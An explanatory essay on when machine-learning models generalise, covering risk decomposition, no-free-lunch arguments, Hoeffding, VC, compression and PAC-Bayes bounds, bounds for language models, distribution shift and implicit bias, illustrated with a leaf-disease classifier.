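# Generalisation in Machine Learning: When a Model Trained on a Small Sample Can Be Trusted on Unseen Data

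## From a finite sample to all future inputs

In machine learning, a program finds a rule from a set of examples instead of following one written by a person. Generalisation is the extent to which that rule also holds for cases outside the examples. The examples are finite and usually a tiny fraction of the cases the program will later handle, so anyone who relies on the program needs some reason to think that they represent the rest.

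Suppose a plant nursery wants a program that takes a photograph of an apple leaf and answers "diseased" or "healthy". The photograph is the input, x, and the correct answer is its label, y. The staff photograph 4,000 leaves, and a plant pathologist labels each picture. A learning algorithm then uses the labelled pictures to choose a model, which is a function f that takes any photograph and returns an answer. This model is a classifier because its answers are categories. The loss, ℓ(f(x), y), measures how bad the answer f(x) is when the correct answer is y. The simplest choice, zero-one loss, is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise.

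The same terms apply to much larger systems. When a language model learns to continue text, the input is the text so far, the label is the next word or piece of a word, and the loss is high if the model gave the label a low probability. A reinforcement-learning agent, which learns by trial and reward, has no labels, and missed reward takes the place of the loss.

A probability distribution over pairs (x, y) specifies how often each kind of photograph turns up with each label. Call the one behind the nursery's pictures P, the training distribution. The usual theory assumes that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), which means that every example comes from the same P and that no example carries information about the others. Ten shots of one leaf break the independence, and a new camera halfway through the season means that the pictures no longer all come from one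 distribution. The risk of f on P is its expected loss:

R(f, P) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], for a pair (x, y) that comes from P

With zero-one loss this is the error rate over an unlimited supply of such photographs. Nobody has the unlimited supply, so nobody can compute it. What the staff can compute is the empirical risk, the average loss on the sample S of n examples that they do have:

R̂(f, S) = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

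Most learning algorithms choose f largely by reducing the empirical risk, so the empirical risk tends to underestimate R(f, P). Practitioners therefore split their data. The nursery staff use 2,400 photographs as a training set to fit the model and 800 as a validation set to compare candidate models and settings. They keep the last 800 as a held-out test set, which they don't use until every choice is final. The chosen model's validation loss also tends to be too low, though less so, because the model may have been chosen partly for doing well on those particular photographs by chance. The test set had no influence on f, so the average loss on it is an unbiased estimate of R(f, P).

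### What the sample leaves open

The basic difficulty is easier to see in a much smaller example, where we can count every possibility. Suppose each input is a string of ten bits, such as the answers to ten yes/no questions about a leaf, and each label is "yes" or "no". There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible inputs and 2¹⁰²⁴ functions that assign a label to each. A learner sees the correct labels of 100 distinct inputs, which rules out nearly all of these functions. But the other 924 inputs could still have either label, so 2⁹²⁴ functions, a number with 279 digits, fit the sample perfectly. Fixing the label of any one unseen input leaves 923 inputs free, so exactly half of the remaining functions, 2⁹²³, assign it "yes" and the other half assign it "no".

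In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) count the functions that fit a sample in the general case. With n possible inputs, k labels and m inputs seen, kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit, and kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of them assign any given label to any given unseen input. More data reduces the number of functions that fit, but those that remain are still split equally among the labels on each unseen input. With two labels, after 1,023 of the 1,024 inputs have been seen, two functions remain, and they assign different labels to the last input.

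A cleverer guess does not help either. Whatever the learner predicts for the 924 unseen inputs, exactly one surviving function agrees with every prediction and exactly one disagrees with every prediction. If all surviving functions count equally, the number of mistakes has the same distribution as the number of heads in 924 tosses of a fair coin, with a mean of 462 and a standard deviation of about 15. The learner's error rate on unseen inputs falls between 45% and 55% for about 99.7% of the surviving functions.

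Ebtekar and colleagues give the example of an unknown function on the whole numbers from 0 to 18 that has returned 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. The function f(x) = x fits these observations and returns 0 for 0. The remainder of x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) after division by 19 fits them equally well and returns 9 for 0. Almost everybody will predict 0, although the observations don't favour either answer. This preference is an inductive bias, the general name for whatever makes a learning method prefer one function over another that fits the sample equally well.

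### The no-free-lunch theorem and the reply to it

In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, David Wolpert (1996) turned this kind of counting into a theorem about learning algorithms. He showed that for any two algorithms A and B there are, loosely speaking, as many target functions on which A has the lower expected error outside the training set as there are on which B does. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) states that for yes/no problems, averaged uniformly over all possible problems, every algorithm has an expected error of exactly 1/2 on inputs it has not seen. This is true even of an algorithm that compares several methods on held-out data and adopts the worst. The result needs a loss like zero-one loss; Wolpert noted that under squared error some algorithms do have an advantage from the start. David Hume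 raised an earlier version of this problem, the problem of induction, in 1739. He argued that logic cannot justify the step from observed cases to unobserved ones, because "it implies no contradiction that the course of nature may change", and that experience cannot justify it either, because any appeal to past success already assumes that the future will resemble the past. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* connects the no-free-lunch theorems with Hume's argument about logic, since they show that for any algorithm there are possible situations in which it does badly.

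The obvious reply is that real problems are not drawn uniformly from the set of all functions. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, made this precise using the length of the shortest computer program that reproduces a given list of labels. A list picked uniformly at random almost always needs a program about as long as the list itself. In the ten-bit world, a complete labelling is 1,024 bits long, and at most one labelling in 2⁹⁹ has a program that saves 100 bits or more. Goldblum and colleagues used trained image-recognition networks to compress the labels of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs. The compressed labels and the description of the network together took far fewer bits than the plain list, which would almost never happen with labels picked at random.

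The uniform average describes a world in which learning is impossible, and ours does not look like that world. Wolpert (2020) argues in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that this settles less than it seems to. He says he offered the uniform distribution as a tool for comparing algorithms, never as a description of reality. Knowing that real problems are not uniform does not tell anyone which algorithm to use, because the algorithm has to match the particular way in which they are not uniform. Ebtekar and colleagues add that a good track record alone cannot justify the choice of algorithm, because the step from past problems to the next one is itself a learning problem, and the same counting argument applies to it.

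Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the demand is misplaced, because nobody who fits a model needs a general proof that learning will work in the world. A standard algorithm takes as input the data and a set of candidate functions that the user has reason to consider, and one can ask whether it does well relative to that set. This seems right as an account of practice, though it does not answer Hume, since someone still has to defend the choice of candidates. For the nursery, it replaces an unanswerable question about nature with a narrower one about apple leaves, which the pathologist may be able to help answer.

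The no-free-lunch theorem counts errors only on unseen inputs, while risk counts errors on all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs. Suppose a learner in the ten-bit world memorises its 100 examples and tosses a coin for every other input. If all 1,024 inputs are equally common, its risk is about 45%. If the 100 it has seen make up 95% of the inputs that occur, its risk is 2.5%, however arbitrary the true function is. A test on fresh examples from P also estimates a finished model's risk on P whatever the true function is. If learning were impossible, the test error would be near 50%. The theorem means that, without assumptions about the problem, nobody can guarantee that an algorithm will find a good model, but people can still test whether the model it found is good on P.

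### From the training distribution to use

P, however, is where the photographs came from, and the model may have to work somewhere else. Say the nursery took all its pictures indoors, on a white board, under the same lamp, and then offers the classifier to apple growers, who photograph leaves on the tree with their own phones and in all weathers. Their pictures come from another distribution, Q, the deployment distribution. What matters to the growers is R(f, Q), and one can write it as a sum:

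R(f, Q) = R̂(f, S) + [R(f, P) − R̂(f, S)] + [R(f, Q) − R(f, P)]

or, in words,

deployment risk = empirical risk + generalisation gap + change in risk caused by distribution shift

where S is now the training set, and distribution shift means any difference between P and Q. The right-hand side cancels down to the left, so the equation holds for every model and involves no theory whatever. It is bookkeeping, and its use is that different kinds of evidence bear on different entries.

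Suppose the classifier mislabels 24 of its 2,400 training photographs (1%) and 32 of the 800 in the test set (4%). Growers then send in 1,000 photographs, the pathologist labels them, and the classifier proves wrong on 130 of them (13%). If we treat these figures as exact, the 13% consists of 1 point of empirical risk, 3 points of generalisation gap and 9 points of shift.

The training record gives only the empirical risk, 1%. The 4% error on the held-out test set is the empirical risk plus the gap, so the gap is 3 points. Mathematical bounds also address the gap without a test set, using the size of the sample and the range of functions that the algorithm could have chosen. Neither method accounts for the remaining 9 points. A test set of 80,000 nursery photographs would estimate the 4% very precisely, but the growers would still face an error rate of 13%.

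Evidence about the shift has to come from outside P. The most direct evidence is labelled photographs from growers. Other evidence can come from stress tests on inputs chosen to differ from the training data in a known way, such as the same leaves at dusk, or from knowledge of how the two sets of pictures were produced. The essay *No Free Dessert in Machine Learning* makes the same distinction, between generalisation from seen to unseen data and generalisation from training to application. The second also requires finding the selection biases in the training data, arranging outside evaluations and monitoring the model once it is in use. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, places distribution shift among the questions that the classical theory of approximation, optimisation and generalisation cannot cover alone.

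Terms in the sum can be negative. For example, growers might mostly photograph leaves with advanced disease, which are easy to classify, and the shift would then lower the risk. An increase in one term can also cancel a reduction in another. If the staff train the model further until it makes no mistakes on the training set, but its risk on P stays at 4%, the empirical risk falls by one percentage point, the gap grows by the same amount, and users see no improvement.

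### What trust can mean

The 13% is an average, and a person who asks whether to trust the classifier may not be asking about an average at all.

R(f, Q) is the correct figure for someone who acts on thousands of answers and bears the combined effect of the errors, because that person wants a model that is right on average. A cooperative that uses the model to estimate how many of its members' leaves are diseased is roughly in this position, provided it knows whether the model tends to overcount or undercount them.

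A grower with one photograph cares about the probability of a mistake given that input x, which can be far from the average error rate. Suppose 80% of the growers' pictures are taken in daylight and the model errs on 5% of them, while the other 20% are taken at dusk and it errs on 45%. The average error rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 45% = 13%, but no grower faces a 13% chance of error. To show a grower which situation she is in, the model has to provide a signal with each prediction, such as a confidence score that tracks its real error rate, or have the option to give no answer.

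A third person wants a model that is never badly wrong. Fire blight, a bacterial disease, can kill an apple tree and spread through an orchard, so calling an infected leaf healthy is much worse than a false alarm. False alarms still matter, since a program that answers "diseased" to every photograph would never miss fire blight but would be useless to the other two people. If one photograph in 5,000 shows fire blight and the model calls every one of them healthy, this adds only 0.02 points to the error rate. With a loss of 1,000 for a missed case of fire blight and 1 for any other mistake, the missed cases add 0.2 to the risk, more than all the other mistakes together (0.13). A different loss can therefore make a severe failure noticeable in the average, but only if someone thought of the failure beforehand and the sample contains it. There is about an 82% chance that none of the 1,000 photographs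 the growers sent in shows fire blight, and in that case the measured error rate would be 13% whether or not the model can recognise the disease.

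## What a sample guarantees about inputs from the same distribution

In the nursery example, the classifier mislabelled 4% of the 800 test photographs, and the calculation treated that 4% as the classifier's true error rate on P. Another 800 photographs would have given a somewhat different figure, and nobody can tell whether this one is too high or too low. Statistical learning theory gives a limit on how far such a figure is likely to be from the true rate. It can also give a limit, though a wider one, in the harder case where the only figure available is the error on the training examples.

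### One model, fixed in advance

Suppose a model f is finished, and someone then collects n new labelled examples from P. Each example gives one loss, the n losses are independent, and their average is R̂(f, S). The statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 that an average of this kind rarely strays far from its expected value. If the losses lie in a range of width Δ, then for any margin t

Pr[ R(f, P) ≥ R̂(f, S) + t ] ≤ exp(−2nt²/Δ²)

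To use the inequality, choose a tolerable probability of failure, δ, set the right-hand side equal to it and solve for t:

t = Δ × √[ ln(1/δ) / (2n) ]

For zero-one loss, Δ is 1. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3.0, so t is √(3.0/2,000) = 0.039. We can therefore be 95% confident that the true error exceeds the measured error by at most 3.9 percentage points. For the nursery's 800 test photographs, the margin is 4.3 points, so the classifier's error rate on P is at most 8.3% at the same confidence level.

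The 95% describes the procedure, meaning that at most one in twenty of all possible samples of 1,000 understate the true error by more than 3.9 points. Nothing in a sample shows whether it is one of those. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many examples. It does not depend on the size of f, so it is the same for a rule with one parameter and a network with a trillion. It also does not depend on the true rule behind the labels, so the no-free-lunch theorem does not rule out this guarantee.

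### Choosing a model with the same examples

The guarantee can fail when the same examples are used both to choose a model and to estimate its error rate. Suppose we create a million functions by tossing a coin to decide each one's label for every possible photograph. Each has a true error rate of 50%. On 1,000 examples, a typical function gets about 500 wrong, give or take 16, but the luckiest of the million will get only about 423 wrong. Anyone who picks that function and adds Hoeffding's margin will wrongly conclude that its error rate is at most 46.2%.

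Wilson (2025) notes in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that once the training data determine the model, its empirical risk is no longer a sum of independent terms, because every example has influenced the function that produces all the losses. The proof then fails because Hoeffding's inequality does not apply.

The repair is to demand that the margin hold for every candidate at once, so that it holds for whichever one the data pick out. This uses the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. With M candidates, all of them on the list before anyone sees the data, allow each a failure probability of δ/M. The total stays at δ, and the margin becomes

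t = Δ × √[ (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ]

For a million candidates, ln M is 13.8, and the margin on 1,000 examples rises from 3.9 to 9.2 points. The lucky coin-toss function, with a measured error of 42.3%, now has an upper limit of 51.5%, which is correct because its true error is 50%. A thousand times as many candidates would raise the margin only to 10.9 points, because the margin depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates. When the nursery staff compare 50 settings on their 800 validation photographs, their margin is 6.6 points, compared with 4.3 for a single setting.

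In the ten-bit world, the choice of candidates greatly affects the margin. If the list contains all 2¹⁰²⁴ functions and the sample has 100 examples, the margin is 189 points. Since no error rate exceeds 100%, this bound is vacuous, meaning that it is true of any model. If the list contains only the 22 functions that depend on a single bit or on none, the margin falls to 17 points. The calculation does not assume that the truth is one of the 22. If it isn't, the best of them will probably do badly on the sample, and the limit on its risk will be high but still correct. This is the kind of guarantee relative to a set of candidates that Sterkenburg and Grünwald have in mind.

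### Infinite families and the VC dimension

Most families of models have infinitely many members. For example, the rule "diseased if more than a share s of the leaf is brown" gives a different model for every s. But on any 1,000 photographs, these rules can produce at most 1,001 different lists of answers, because the answers depend only on where s falls among the brown shares of the 1,000 leaves. In 1971 Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis built a general theory on this observation. The VC dimension of a family is the largest number d such that the family can label some set of d inputs in all 2ᵈ ways. For the brown-leaf rules it is 1, because they can give a single leaf either label, but no rule labels the browner of two leaves healthy and the other diseased. For straight lines that split a plane into a "yes" side and a "no" side, it is 3.

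With high probability, every member of a family with VC dimension d then satisfies

R(f, P) ≤ R̂(f, S) + (a constant) × √( d ln n / n )

Ignoring the constant, the margin with 10,000 examples is about 5 points at d = 3 and above 100 points at d = 1,100. A large neural network can fit its whole training set even when the labels are random, so its VC dimension is at least n and the bound is vacuous however many examples there are. This is reasonable for a bound that covers the whole family, because some networks in it fit every training example and get nearly everything else wrong.

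If training never picks those bad networks, the bound needs to cover only the ones that training can reach. Many researchers therefore replaced the count of parameters with measures such as the distance that the weights move during training. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, checked how two such bounds change as the training set grows. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, until each network classified 99% of its training images correctly by a wide margin. With m training images, the test error fell roughly as 1/m^0.43, but the bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68 because the weights moved further when there were more images to fit. These bounds can therefore hardly explain why more data reduce test error.

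Nagarajan and Kolter also proved that in some cases no repair of this kind is possible. Uniform-convergence guarantees are those that hold for all models in a set at once. They constructed settings, one of them with a linear classifier, in which gradient descent reliably finds a model with a true error below some small ε. They then narrowed the set as far as possible, to models that gradient descent actually outputs and that have an error below ε. Even for this set, any two-sided uniform-convergence bound is at least 1 − ε. For nearly every sample, the set contains a model, trained on other data, that gets almost all of that sample wrong, although such mistakes are very rare under P. The decision boundaries are simple on a large scale but intricate on a microscopic one, and this intricacy inflates any bound that must cover every combination of model and sample. They add that the result does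 not rule out uniform convergence succeeding when training includes an explicit penalty on large weights.

### Paying by the bit

The union bound and the VC bound use the same margin for every model, but nothing requires this. Before seeing any data, give each candidate f on a countable list a weight π(f), so that the weights sum to at most 1. The list of weights is a prior. Now allow f a failure probability of π(f) × δ in place of δ/M. Hoeffding's inequality gives each model a margin of its own, the failure probabilities still add up to at most δ, and so with probability at least 1 − δ, for every f on the list,

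R(f, P) ≤ R̂(f, S) + Δ × √[ (ln(1/π(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ]

This is the countable-hypothesis bound as Wilson states it. If each of M hypotheses has prior weight 1/M, it reduces to the union bound. The only firm condition on the prior π is that it must not depend on the sample. It does not have to be true, or even plausible, and the training algorithm may ignore it. A bad choice of prior only makes the bound loose. The bound covers neural networks because a computer stores each weight with finite precision, so there are finitely many possible networks.

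A convenient prior favours models with a short description. If C(f) is the number of bits in a file from which a fixed program can reconstruct f, there is a prior for which

ln(1/π(f)) ≤ C(f) ln 2 + 2 ln C(f)

where the second term covers the cost of marking where the file ends. The file can leave out whatever was settled before the sample came in, such as the architecture or the weights of an existing model that somebody is about to adapt. Only the change counts.

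With 10,000 examples, 95% confidence and a loss between 0 and 1, a change that fits in 80 bits gives a numerator of 55.5 + 8.8 + 3.0 = 67.2 and a margin of √(67.2/20,000), or about 6 percentage points. At 800 bits, the margin is about 17 points. A network with a billion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 16 billion bits, which gives a margin of over 74,000 points. Reducing that margin to 10 points would take about 550 billion independent examples.

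Short files lead to good guarantees because there are few of them. There are only 2⁸⁰ different files of 80 bits, and any of them is unlikely to fit 10,000 labels much better than it would fit new data from the same distribution. With 2^(16 billion) files, many will fit the labels by luck. Goldblum and colleagues use the same counting to argue that hardly any random list of labels is compressible.

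Bounds based on description length can also apply to prompts. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) kept a language model's weights fixed and searched for the best instruction for detecting hate speech in online comments. As the prior, they used the probability that a language model gives to the instruction after a short description of the task. Under this prior, "Is this hate speech?" takes about 25 bits to encode, while a long instruction found by searching for accuracy alone takes about 120. With 160 examples and 90% confidence, the upper limit on the error was 46.8% for the short instruction and would have been 95.3% for the long one. The measured test errors were 11.2% and 14.1%. The bound ranks the two instructions correctly, but it is a poor guarantee, because 46.8% is barely below the 50% error of random guessing on a yes/no task.

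PAC-Bayes bounds, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", extend the same idea from a single model to a distribution ρ over models. Each time an input arrives, a model drawn at random from ρ answers it. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, give the theorem, which goes back to David McAllester, in this form:

average risk under ρ ≤ average empirical risk under ρ + Δ × √[ (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) ]

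KL(ρ‖π), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(ρ(f)/π(f)) over models drawn from ρ. It measures how far the data have moved ρ from the prior π. If ρ puts all its probability on one model, KL is ln(1/π(f)), and the result is almost the countable-hypothesis bound. Spreading ρ over several models with similar prior probabilities makes KL smaller. For example, if 1,024 models fit about equally well and each has prior probability 2⁻⁸⁰, choosing one of them gives a KL of 80 bits. A uniform ρ over all of them gives only 70, because it leaves out the 10 bits needed to specify which one to use.

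Nagarajan and Kolter prove that PAC-Bayes bounds are also nearly vacuous in their settings, whereas Wilson holds that these bounds have accounted for the generalisation of deep networks for decades. The two positions are largely compatible. The negative result concerns particular constructions and the models exactly as gradient descent leaves them, while Wilson's evidence consists of particular trained models whose computed bounds are informative. One is an image classifier with millions of parameters. With 95% confidence, its error on CIFAR-10 is at most 16.6%, compared with 90% for random guessing. Finding out whether a bound of this type is informative for a given network requires computing it.

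### How far the bounds reach for language models

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first informative bounds for language-model pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text.

Tokens in a text depend on each other, so Lotfi and colleagues treated whole documents as the independent examples. Hoeffding's inequality needs a finite Δ, but the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, has no upper limit. They therefore mixed the model's predictions with a small share α of a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. If α is 1% and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, every token gets a probability of at least one in five million, and the loss never exceeds about 22 bits. The third obstacle was file size.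 Their method, SubLoRA, starts from random weights and allows only changes that a short list of numbers can describe. It restricts the change in each weight matrix to a product of two thin matrices, an existing technique called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), and then restricts the entries of those matrices to a random low-dimensional subspace. The bound on next-token error was vacuous with LoRA alone but informative with SubLoRA, including for a model with more than 800 million parameters.

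The larger models got better bounds because they reached the same fit with fewer bits. Lotfi and colleagues take this to refute the idea that large models merely repeat their training text. But "informative" here only means better than random guessing, and a random guess among 50,000 tokens is wrong 99.998% of the time. The bound also covers only a model trained under these severe restrictions, and such a model is weaker than one trained in the ordinary way. A follow-up, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), counts single tokens as data points, which makes n far larger, and Wilson reports that the approach extends to models with billions of parameters.

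Much of the training that shapes current models comes after this stage. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes answers to problems, a program checks them, and training makes the successful answers more likely. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, worked out bounds for this setting. It has a second source of chance besides the choice of problems, since the model draws its answers at random and may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. The authors draw all the random numbers in advance, so that each answer is a fixed function of the problem, the random numbers and the model. Hoeffding's inequality and the prior then work as before. With n training problems, k answers to each and a reward of 0 or 1, the true accuracy is at least the measured accuracy minus

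(1 + 1/√k) × √[ (C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) ]

where C is the length in bits of the change to the original model.

The remaining task is to make C small without ruining the model. Zhu and colleagues use the fact that the bound depends on the final model and not on how it was found. They start from Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, and train a "teacher" by ordinary reinforcement learning with a large LoRA update. They then distil the teacher into a "student", the same base model with a tiny update, which writes its own answers and learns to match the teacher's probabilities token by token. The student's update has 3,984 adjustable numbers, 16 in each of 249 places. Finally, they quantise these numbers, rounding each to one of five values, and compress the result. The finished updates take between 3,426 and 7,987 bits, less than a kilobyte, and are on average 14,796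 times more compressible than the teachers'. The students keep 84 to 97% of the teachers' accuracy.

Zhu and colleagues did this separately for mathematics, programming, general knowledge and translating questions into database queries. At 95% confidence, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the base model's accuracy. The formula explains why the gap between guaranteed and measured accuracy varies. For mathematics, a 7,726-bit update and 456,285 training problems give a penalty of 8.6 points. Measuring accuracy on a random 4,096 of the problems instead of all of them adds another 2.2 points. The database update is about as long, but with 2.5 million problems its total penalty is only 6 points.

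Each step in the procedure matters. Without distillation, the guarantees were 15% lower on average, and a standard LoRA update to the same model, even of the smallest rank, made them vacuous. For database queries, in a separate calculation with the three-valued reward used in training, the base model scored 0.04 and the student 0.64, with a guarantee of 0.56. Part of that gain may come from learning the format, because the checker accepts an answer only inside particular tags. The guarantee also requires a prior that does not depend on the sample. The mathematics problems come from a public collection older than the base model. If any of them were in its pretraining data, the guarantee is not strictly valid.

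### Which model has the guarantee

Zhu and colleagues' figures apply to the compressed student. The more accurate teacher, which many people would rather use, has no guarantee. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, object to the whole approach because nothing controls the relation between the original and its compressed version, so a tight bound for one need not be informative about the other. They propose a bound that divides the input space into regions and counts the training examples in each. For a large image classifier with a validation error of 20%, they report an upper limit of 30% without changing the model. However, Bazinet and colleagues class Than and Phan's guarantees as vacuous.

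Bazinet and colleagues have a different solution, which is easy to follow for zero-one loss. Whenever the original model makes a mistake, either the compressed model makes one too or the two disagree. The original's error rate is therefore at most the compressed model's error rate plus the rate of disagreement, which can be measured without labels. Suppose the nursery has a compressed classifier with a guaranteed error of at most 12%, and the two versions disagree on 3% of 10,000 new, unlabelled photographs. If the bounds on the compressed model's error and on the disagreement each hold with 97.5% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality adds a margin of 1.4 points to the measured disagreement, and the original's error rate is at most 12 + 3 + 1.4 = 16.4% with 95% confidence. The method works well when the compressed model imitates the original closely, but it needs a supply of fresh inputs.

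None of these methods is necessary when fresh labelled inputs are available. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, derive a bound from the number of internal features that a trained language model uses. They concede that a plain Hoeffding bound on the same model would be tighter, but argue that it gives no insight into why the model generalises. Zhu and colleagues present their bounds as a way to verify a specialised model before deployment, but a plain bound would have served that purpose better. If they had kept 4,096 problems out of training, the plain margin would have been 1.9 points instead of 6 to 11, and the bound would have covered the uncompressed teacher. Compression bounds do let all the labelled data go into training, which matters when labels are scarce, but scarce labels also make these bounds loose. At present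 their main value is explanatory, because they show that a model with billions of parameters can generalise for a reason that one can state and measure.

### Averages, and the distribution behind them

Every bound in this section limits an average loss, and the average is less informative when the loss has a wider range, Δ. If a missed case of fire blight has a loss of 1,000, Δ is 1,000, and Hoeffding's margin on 1,000 photographs is 39, while the growers' risk was about 0.33. The nursery would need 150 million labelled photographs to reduce the margin to 0.1. The margin also widens for a subgroup, though less severely. If 200 of the 1,000 photographs show leaves at dusk, the margin for dusk alone is 8.7 percentage points.

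The guarantees also cover only inputs drawn from P, the distribution the sample came from. The first limitation Zhu and colleagues list is that, without labelled data from the new domain, their bounds fail under distribution shift.

Zhu and colleagues show that the compression penalty drops out for a labelled sample from a new distribution, provided that nobody used the sample to choose the model. The choice of model then doesn't depend on the sample, so no union over candidates is necessary, and the margin depends only on the sample's size and the number of answers per problem. The growers' 1,000 photographs are such a sample. The classifier got 13% of them wrong, so with 95% confidence its error rate on Q is at most 16.9%, however much the orchard pictures differ from the ones on the white board.

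## Why networks that can memorise their data still generalise

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that large networks can fit random labels, which makes the VC bound uninformative for them. They took the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10, which fall into ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one. They then trained several standard image classifiers on the result, using the same networks and training settings as for the true labels.

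One of the networks was a small version of Inception, an image classifier, with about 1.65 million parameters. Trained on the true labels, it correctly classified 100% of the training images and 85.75% of the test images. It also fit all the training images when their labels were random, and training took only slightly longer, but its test accuracy fell to 9.78%, about what guessing among ten classes would give. On ImageNet, with more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network learned 95.2% of the random labels. The networks could also fit images of pure noise.

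A network needs surprisingly few weights to memorise its training data. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n inputs of d numbers each. They trained on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images of 28 × 28 pixels in three colours, so n is 50,000, d is 2,352 and 102,352 weights are enough. The small Inception network has 16 times as many.

The two training runs differed only in the labels. Both used the same network size, architecture and training algorithm, so none of these alone can explain why one run generalised and the other did not. A network confined to a simple set of functions would have failed to fit the random labels, as *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) points out. This counts against the possible explanation that training reaches only a small, simple part of what the network could represent.

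Regularisation, the use of measures that discourage a network from fitting chance patterns in the sample, does not explain this generalisation either. When Zhang and colleagues switched off random image cropping and a penalty on large weights, Inception's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 89.05% to 85.75%. On ImageNet, switching off all such measures lowered accuracy by 18 points to 59.8%, still far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing.

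### A preference in place of a restriction

Many functions fit the true labels, and most of them are useless on new images. What matters is which of them training produces, and that depends on inductive bias. Wilson explains the idea with a polynomial f(x) = w₀ + w₁x + … + w_J x^J of high order J. Training minimises the sum

misfit to the data + (γ⁰w₀² + γ¹w₁² + … + γ^J w_J²), with γ > 1

so each higher power of x carries a heavier penalty than the one before.

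Suppose J is 3 and the data are three points on the line y = x, at x = −1, 0 and 1. Because x³ − x is zero at all three points, every curve of the form (1 − c)x + cx³ passes through them, so the data don't determine c. The penalty on such a curve is γ(1 − c)² + γ³c², which is smallest at c = 1/(1 + γ²). With γ = 1, which penalises all powers equally, c is 1/2 and the curve predicts 5 at x = 2. With γ = 10, c is about 0.01 and the prediction is 2.06, close to the straight line's value of 2. Wilson describes the outcome as the straight line, though a squared penalty leaves a small cubic term that shrinks towards zero as γ grows.

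If the data do bend, the misfit outweighs the penalty and the model uses the higher powers. Wilson gives an example of a 150th-order polynomial with this penalty that follows both simple and complicated curves sensibly and also fits pure noise exactly. He calls the penalty a soft inductive bias, in contrast to a restriction that removes the higher powers altogether. On three problems, a 15th-order polynomial with the graded penalty did at least as well as both a 2nd-order polynomial and a 15th-order one without the penalty, at every training set size tested. This is a small-scale version of the random-label result, in which a model that can memorise anything still generalises when there is a simple pattern to find.

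### Where a network's bias comes from

Nobody writes a graded penalty into a neural network, so its bias must come from elsewhere. The most visible source is the architecture. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image, so what it learns in one part of the image also applies in the rest. A fully connected network has separate weights for every pixel. Zhang and colleagues trained both kinds on CIFAR-10 without regularisation, using networks with 1.2 to 1.7 million parameters. All of them classified every training image correctly, so training accuracy gave no way to tell them apart. On the test images, the two convolutional networks scored 85.75% and 76.07%, and the two fully connected ones 52.39% and 50.51%.

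The training algorithm is a second source of generalisation. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Suppose a linear model has two weights and a single training example with features (1, 2) and target 5. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit perfectly, such as (5, 0), (3, 1) or (1, 2). With squared loss, every step is a multiple of the example's features, so weights that start at (0, 0) can move only along the line through (0, 0) and (1, 2). The only perfect fit on that line is (1, 2). It also has the smallest norm, or distance from zero, of all the perfect fits. Its norm is 2.24, compared with 5 for (5, 0) and 3.16 for (3, 1).

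Lafon and Thomas (2021), in *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning*, prove this for any linear regression with more weights than examples. Let the rows of a matrix X be the training inputs, none of them a combination of the others, and let y be the list of targets. The gradient of the loss ½‖Xw − y‖² is Xᵀ(Xw − y), which is a weighted sum of the training inputs. Gradient descent from zero can thus only reach weights that are themselves such sums, and exactly one of these fits perfectly:

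w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

Any other perfect fit is this w plus a vector v for which Xv = 0. That vector is at right angles to w, so by Pythagoras's theorem the sum is longer than w. The proof assumes a small enough step size and a starting point that is zero or another weighted sum of the inputs. From any other starting point, training ends at the perfect fit nearest to that point, as Vardi notes in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022). In the two-weight example, training that starts at (2, −1) ends at (3, 1).

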